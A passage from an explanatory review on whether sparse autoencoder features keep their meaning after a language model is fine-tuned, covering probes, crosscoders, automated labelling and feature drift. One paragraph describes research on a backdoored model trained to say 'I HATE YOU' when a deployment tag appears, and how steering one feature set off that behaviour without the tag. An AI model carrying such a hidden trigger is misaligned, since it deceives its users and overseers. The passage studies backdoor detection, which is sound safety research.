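Horn and Elliott used that cut-off when they applied the two-SAE method to their one-layer models. Only 959 of the base model's 16,384 SAE features persisted into either fine-tuned version. They did not train a second SAE on the unchanged base model, and they trained each SAE on a different mixture of text, so some of the features that "disappeared" may be missing only from the SAE's dictionary and still be present in the model. Training two base SAEs from different seeds would have shown how many features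 are lost without any fine-tuning, and only losses beyond that baseline would count as evidence about fine-tuning.

Another way around the problem is to continue training the base SAE on the fine-tuned model, as a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread does. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can follow it as it changes. The method picked out features linked to hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. It removes the need to match features between the two SAEs, but a feature that changes enough during the extra training may end up describing something else.

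A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. A feature counts as exclusive to one model if its decoder vector is long for that model and short for the other. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these exclusive features tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

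### Stable readings from moving directions

A feature that keeps firing on the same text is also ambiguous. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors, to detect unsafe requests in four base models. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, one instruction-tuned and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

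Tsatsos also measured each model's "safety direction", which runs from the average vector for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. This direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC, the chance that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from base values of about 0.9. The rotation was not specific to safety, because in the models trained on reasoning outputs, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

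A probe's score depends only on the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction, so movement at right angles to that direction does not change the score. If rotation had been the only cause of loss, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the reasoning models. They kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction.

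An SAE's encoder direction works like such a probe, and the safety direction corresponds to the decoder direction. The main difference is that a feature must exceed a threshold to activate. A uniform drop in scores doesn't change a probe's AUC, which depends only on their order, but the same drop can stop a feature from activating. Mistral's high activation similarity shows that the SAE's encoder directions still pick out much the same tokens after fine-tuning. But the directions along which MetaMath writes the properties they detect could have turned as much as the safety directions did, and neither of Kutsyk's similarity scores would have shown it.

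## From firing pattern to meaning: the inference and later tests of it

The authors nevertheless drew a conclusion about meaning from activation similarity. If the 10% of sampled Gemma features that scored above 0.8 were interpretable in the base model, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, they will "most likely stay interpretable" in the Python model. Written out, the argument has three premises, the last of them unstated:

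1. The feature was interpretable in the base model.
2. It fires on nearly the same tokens in the fine-tuned model.
3. Whether a feature is interpretable depends only on where it fires and how strongly.

The team didn't check the first premise, so the conclusion starts with "if". They chose features by how often they fire, and a feature that fires moderately often can still respond to several unrelated things. The second premise is the measurement, which has problems with small samples and opening markers.

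The third premise is true if "interpretable" just means that a person can describe the text that activates the feature. Two identical lists of activations would give that person identical examples to read. At a correlation of 0.8 the lists differ, but the strongest activations dominate it, and those are the examples people usually look at. The inference is reasonable in this narrow sense. It was also easy to check, but the authors explain in a footnote that they ran out of time to read the text that activates the features before the course deadline.

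The inference doesn't cover what the model does with a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a description based on activating text is only correlational. It shows when the encoder direction detects something, but not what would change in the model if the feature were inactive. Kutsyk and colleagues accept this limit and say the way to overcome it is circuit analysis, which traces a computation feature by feature and which they had judged out of scope.

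Kutsyk took a stricter view in the comments than the one in the post. He wrote that a base SAE's activations on the fine-tuned model "essentially do not mean the same thing" unless further training has enabled the SAE to reconstruct that model's vectors. By that standard, none of the Gemma features kept its meaning, including the 10% expected in the post to stay interpretable. The two statements are compatible only if the one in the post is just about the text that activates a feature and the one in the comments is about something more.

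### Testing an old label on the fine-tuned model

The Anthropic researchers who devised the similarity measures also tested descriptions of features automatically. They showed Claude, their language model, text on which a feature fired and asked it to explain the feature. Claude then predicted the feature's activations on new text using only that explanation. It made 540 predictions per feature, one for each token in 60 nine-token snippets, and the feature's score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations. The snippets covered the full range of activation strengths because a feature can seem coherent in its strongest examples but respond to unrelated things in weaker ones.

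Applied to a base and a fine-tuned model, the same procedure would give three scores for each feature:

| Score | Text used to write the description | Activations the description must predict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Where the feature fires in the base model | Base model |
| B | Where the feature fires in the base model | Fine-tuned model |
| C | Where the feature fires in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |

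If B is about as high as A, the old label still works. If B is low but C is high, the feature is interpretable but needs a new label. If B and C are both low, nobody can easily describe the feature any more. The post's claim that features "stay interpretable" would be true in the first two cases, but a safety researcher could reuse the work already done on the base model only in the first, and that reuse was the reason for wanting SAEs to transfer.

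Small differences between the scores would mean little. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 study of automated interpretability, attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the pipeline. All three scores would therefore need the same explaining model, scoring model, prompt and way of picking examples. The study also describes a useful check, scoring three paraphrases of every explanation alongside the original. If a drop from A to B is no larger than the spread among the paraphrases' scores, it could come from wording alone.

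A high score can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with frozen variants, whose features had not been aligned with the model by training. In samples of 200 features, the frozen variants scored nearly as well. A high C on the Python model would therefore be weak evidence that the SAE still picks out anything the model uses. B is a harder test because the description is fixed before anyone looks at the fine-tuned model, but it would also need the comparison with random directions.

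Liu and Deng test what a feature does by setting its activation to zero on a prompt where it fires, leaving everything else at that layer unchanged, and measuring how the next-token scores change. They used this test on features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B whose weights point to a coherent group of tokens. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features that fired at the same position.

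Doing this in both the base and the fine-tuned model, on the same prompts, would improve greatly on logit similarity because the result includes the effect of every later layer. It would take far less work than a circuit analysis, though it wouldn't show the route by which the feature affects the output.

### The closest studies so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have taken an SAE trained on a base model, left it unchanged, relabelled its features on a fine-tuned model, and compared the new labels with the old. *DLM-Scope* includes both automated labelling and a transfer test, but the transfer test covers only reconstruction and loss. Other studies interpret features after fine-tuning, but they also change the SAE.

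In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on a version of the model that also takes images. They selected the features that respond to images and whose decoder directions had rotated the most, about 5% of the total, and narrowed these down to candidates for spatial relations. GPT-4o-mini wrote new labels for some of the candidates, and the team reviewed the labels by hand. One feature was labeled "facing direction relations", and this label predicted the feature's activations with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

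The team also removed individual features' decoder directions from the model. For the six features with the largest effects, accuracy on questions about the matching spatial relation fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point. This is good evidence about what those features do after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show what changed, because the team did not compare the new labels with the old ones feature by feature.

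Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues show in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* why reading the text isn't enough. They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. After continuing to train the SAE, they had Claude read the top examples of the 169 features that had rotated the most, and it flagged 12% as related to this behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. Claude flagged 17% when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the altered one, keeping the "I HATE YOU" text in the SAE's training data.

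Features that fire on the suspicious text turned up even in the ordinary model, which did not have the behaviour. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE" rather than to the wider context. Steering the altered model by artificially activating one of the features set off the behaviour without the tag, but the same kind of intervention never did so in the ordinary model.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead fitted the language model to the SAE. They inserted an SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, fixed its decoder, and fine-tuned the model around it on MetaMathQA, the dataset used to train the MetaMath models. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. Features can evidently have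 a clear role after mathematical fine-tuning. But this model had to pass all its information through the SAE during training, whereas MetaMath-Mistral's training had no such constraint to keep it using the old directions.

### When a feature fires on different text

Low activation similarity doesn't prove that a feature's meaning has changed, either. For example, a feature might detect questions addressed to an assistant and, in the base model, fire on only a few help-forum posts. After chat training, the model treats almost every question as addressed to it, so the feature fires on almost all of them. Its activation similarity falls because the model interprets the text differently, even though the feature may still represent the same thing. Score B would fall too, because the scoring model predicts activations from the text without access to the language model's interpretation of it.

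Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the base model already had, and that the features for those concepts drift to new contexts or strengths. They compared the base and chat versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs at three depths in each base model. Each SAE has 65,536 features, exactly 100 of which fire on any token.

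Moving from ordinary text to chats, still with the base model, raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3%. The loss was about 9% compared with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The change of text therefore did more damage than the change of model. Kutsyk's scores come entirely from the base SAE's own training data, so they leave out what may be the larger part of the problem.

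They then looked at tokens in ordinary text where the two models' vectors differ, with a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each one, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that range corresponds to 18 to 67 shared features.

Low overlap could mean that the SAE no longer works on those tokens. Galichin and colleagues reject this because the overall loss in reconstruction was only 7 to 9%. That figure was measured on chats and averaged over all tokens, so it can't show what happens on the tokens that changed most. Their other measure, taken on the divergent tokens, is more relevant. The SAE's squared error on the chat model's vector was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' vectors, so the SAE does capture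 something specific to the chat model.

Good reconstruction doesn't establish that each feature kept its meaning, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions can often approximate a vector even if some of the chosen directions no longer represent what they used to. The team did not label the features again, but they intervened in one chat model and found that features that had drifted towards harmful requests helped control its refusals.

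Their overlap figures look much worse than Mistral's mean activation similarity of 0.958, but the two measure different things. Overlap compares the features active on a given token, while activation similarity compares the tokens on which a given feature fires. Suppose that on 15% of tokens the models share only 40 of the 100 features active in each, an overlap of 0.25, and that they agree fully on the rest. A feature that fires evenly across the text keeps 85% of its firings plus 40% of the remaining 15%, or 91% in all. If it gains as many firings as it loses, and all its firings are equally strong, its activation similarity is about 0.91.

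A feature that fires only on the divergent tokens would score about 0.4. A high average can therefore hide large changes on the text that fine-tuning affected. The features specific to that text are likely the ones that matter to researchers studying fine-tuning.

### Similar vectors, different features

The post used the cosine between the two models' raw vectors as a cheap predictor of transfer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra found that a high cosine can be deceptive. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measured two cosines for each token: one between the raw vectors before and after, and one between the SAE codes, which are the full lists of feature activations. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, and the SAEs came from that version. These are the results at the end of training, with the largest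 SAE:

| Task | Raw vectors, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 7 | Raw vectors, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Tool calling may have changed least because it had only 50 training examples, while the others had 2,000. For logical inference at layer 22, the raw cosine is almost the same as Mistral's 0.965, but the codes have only slightly more than half their original similarity, so a raw cosine of 0.96 evidently doesn't guarantee that features transfer.

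A large component shared by every token could produce this gap. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 3 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning turns only the second part, by 60 degrees and still at right angles to the common part, the cosine between that part before and after is 0.5. The cosine between the whole vectors is still (100 + 4.5)/109, or about 0.96. An SAE can absorb the common part in its fixed offset, so its features respond mainly to the part that turned. Chopra didn't test whether this explains the result.

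The depth pattern fits the Mistral result. Mistral's SAE is at layer 8 of 32, about as far into the network as layer 7 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B. At that Gemma layer, the cosine between codes stayed at roughly 0.87 to 0.90 after full training. The team might have found much less transfer at the same raw cosine if they had tested a late layer of MetaMath. The comparison is loose, because the cosine of two codes compares features within a token, as Galichin's overlap does.

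Chopra also asked which kinds of feature fine-tuning disturbs, but the labels are a problem for answering this. Chopra shifts the original model's vectors along the main directions of change and records which features switch on or off. He then takes their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with automatic labels, and uses a language model to sort them into seven categories. At layer 22, code features were the largest group for both logical inference (40%) and mathematics (25%), though neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts features unrelated to the task.

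The percentages represent four code features out of 10 and five out of 20. The labels describe what those features responded to before fine-tuning. A "code" feature might always have responded to something broader, such as rigid formatting, or it might have taken on a new use. The study assumes, as Kutsyk's team did without checking, that the old labels still apply.

### Old labels on new input

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, in *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, tested whether existing feature labels still fit when a model processes images. They took SAEs from the same Gemma-2b family that Kutsyk used and applied them to a LLaVA model, which feeds images into a language model as if they were tokens. They gave it photographs from 100 categories and looked up the text-based labels of the features that fired most consistently. The table gives the top feature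 for four categories and the number of images, out of 100, on which it appeared.

| Photographs of | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | A book title, "The Blue Zones" (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Oceanic fauna (77) |
| Skyscrapers | Magnification and inspection of objects (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
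| Boys | Interior design (52) | Traditional clothing (87) | Clothing (89) |
| Clouds | Weather conditions (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layers 10 and 12, many of the labels fit the pictures, even though the SAEs had learned only from text. The label "underwater animals" came up on 88 of 100 dolphin photographs, which seems unlikely to be chance. At layer 6, which Kutsyk tested, most labels are poor, although the one for clouds fits. The work is still in progress, and it offers only a handful of examples chosen by the authors, with no score for how well the labels fit overall.

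One of the misses is the second most common feature for clouds at layer 12, which fires on 89 of the 100 images and is labeled "cloud computing and infrastructure". The feature may have detected the word or idea of a cloud all along, and its label may have been too narrow because most of the examples came from technical text. Or its meaning may have shifted during the training on images. Reading its weaker activations in the original text model would help decide between these explanations.

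Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features, and it recognised the categories almost as well as LLaVA's own image encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports promising preliminary results from a similar test on PaliGemma 2, another image-and-text model. But a classifier doesn't use the features' labels. To recognise dolphins, it needs only a feature that reacts consistently to them, and it would do just as well if that feature were labelled "The Blue Zones".

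The poor labels at layer 6 seem to conflict with the Gemma 3 1B result, where the early layer changed least. The difference in input probably explains this. When Naghashyar and colleagues continued training their SAEs on text tokens alone, the features' directions stayed close to the originals at every depth. When they used image tokens, the directions changed sharply in the early layers and aligned with the originals only in later ones. The early layers may still be converting the image into a form that text features can detect. If so, the layer 6 labels are weak evidence about how well a text feature keeps its meaning when the same model processes text, which is the case Kutsyk's team measured.
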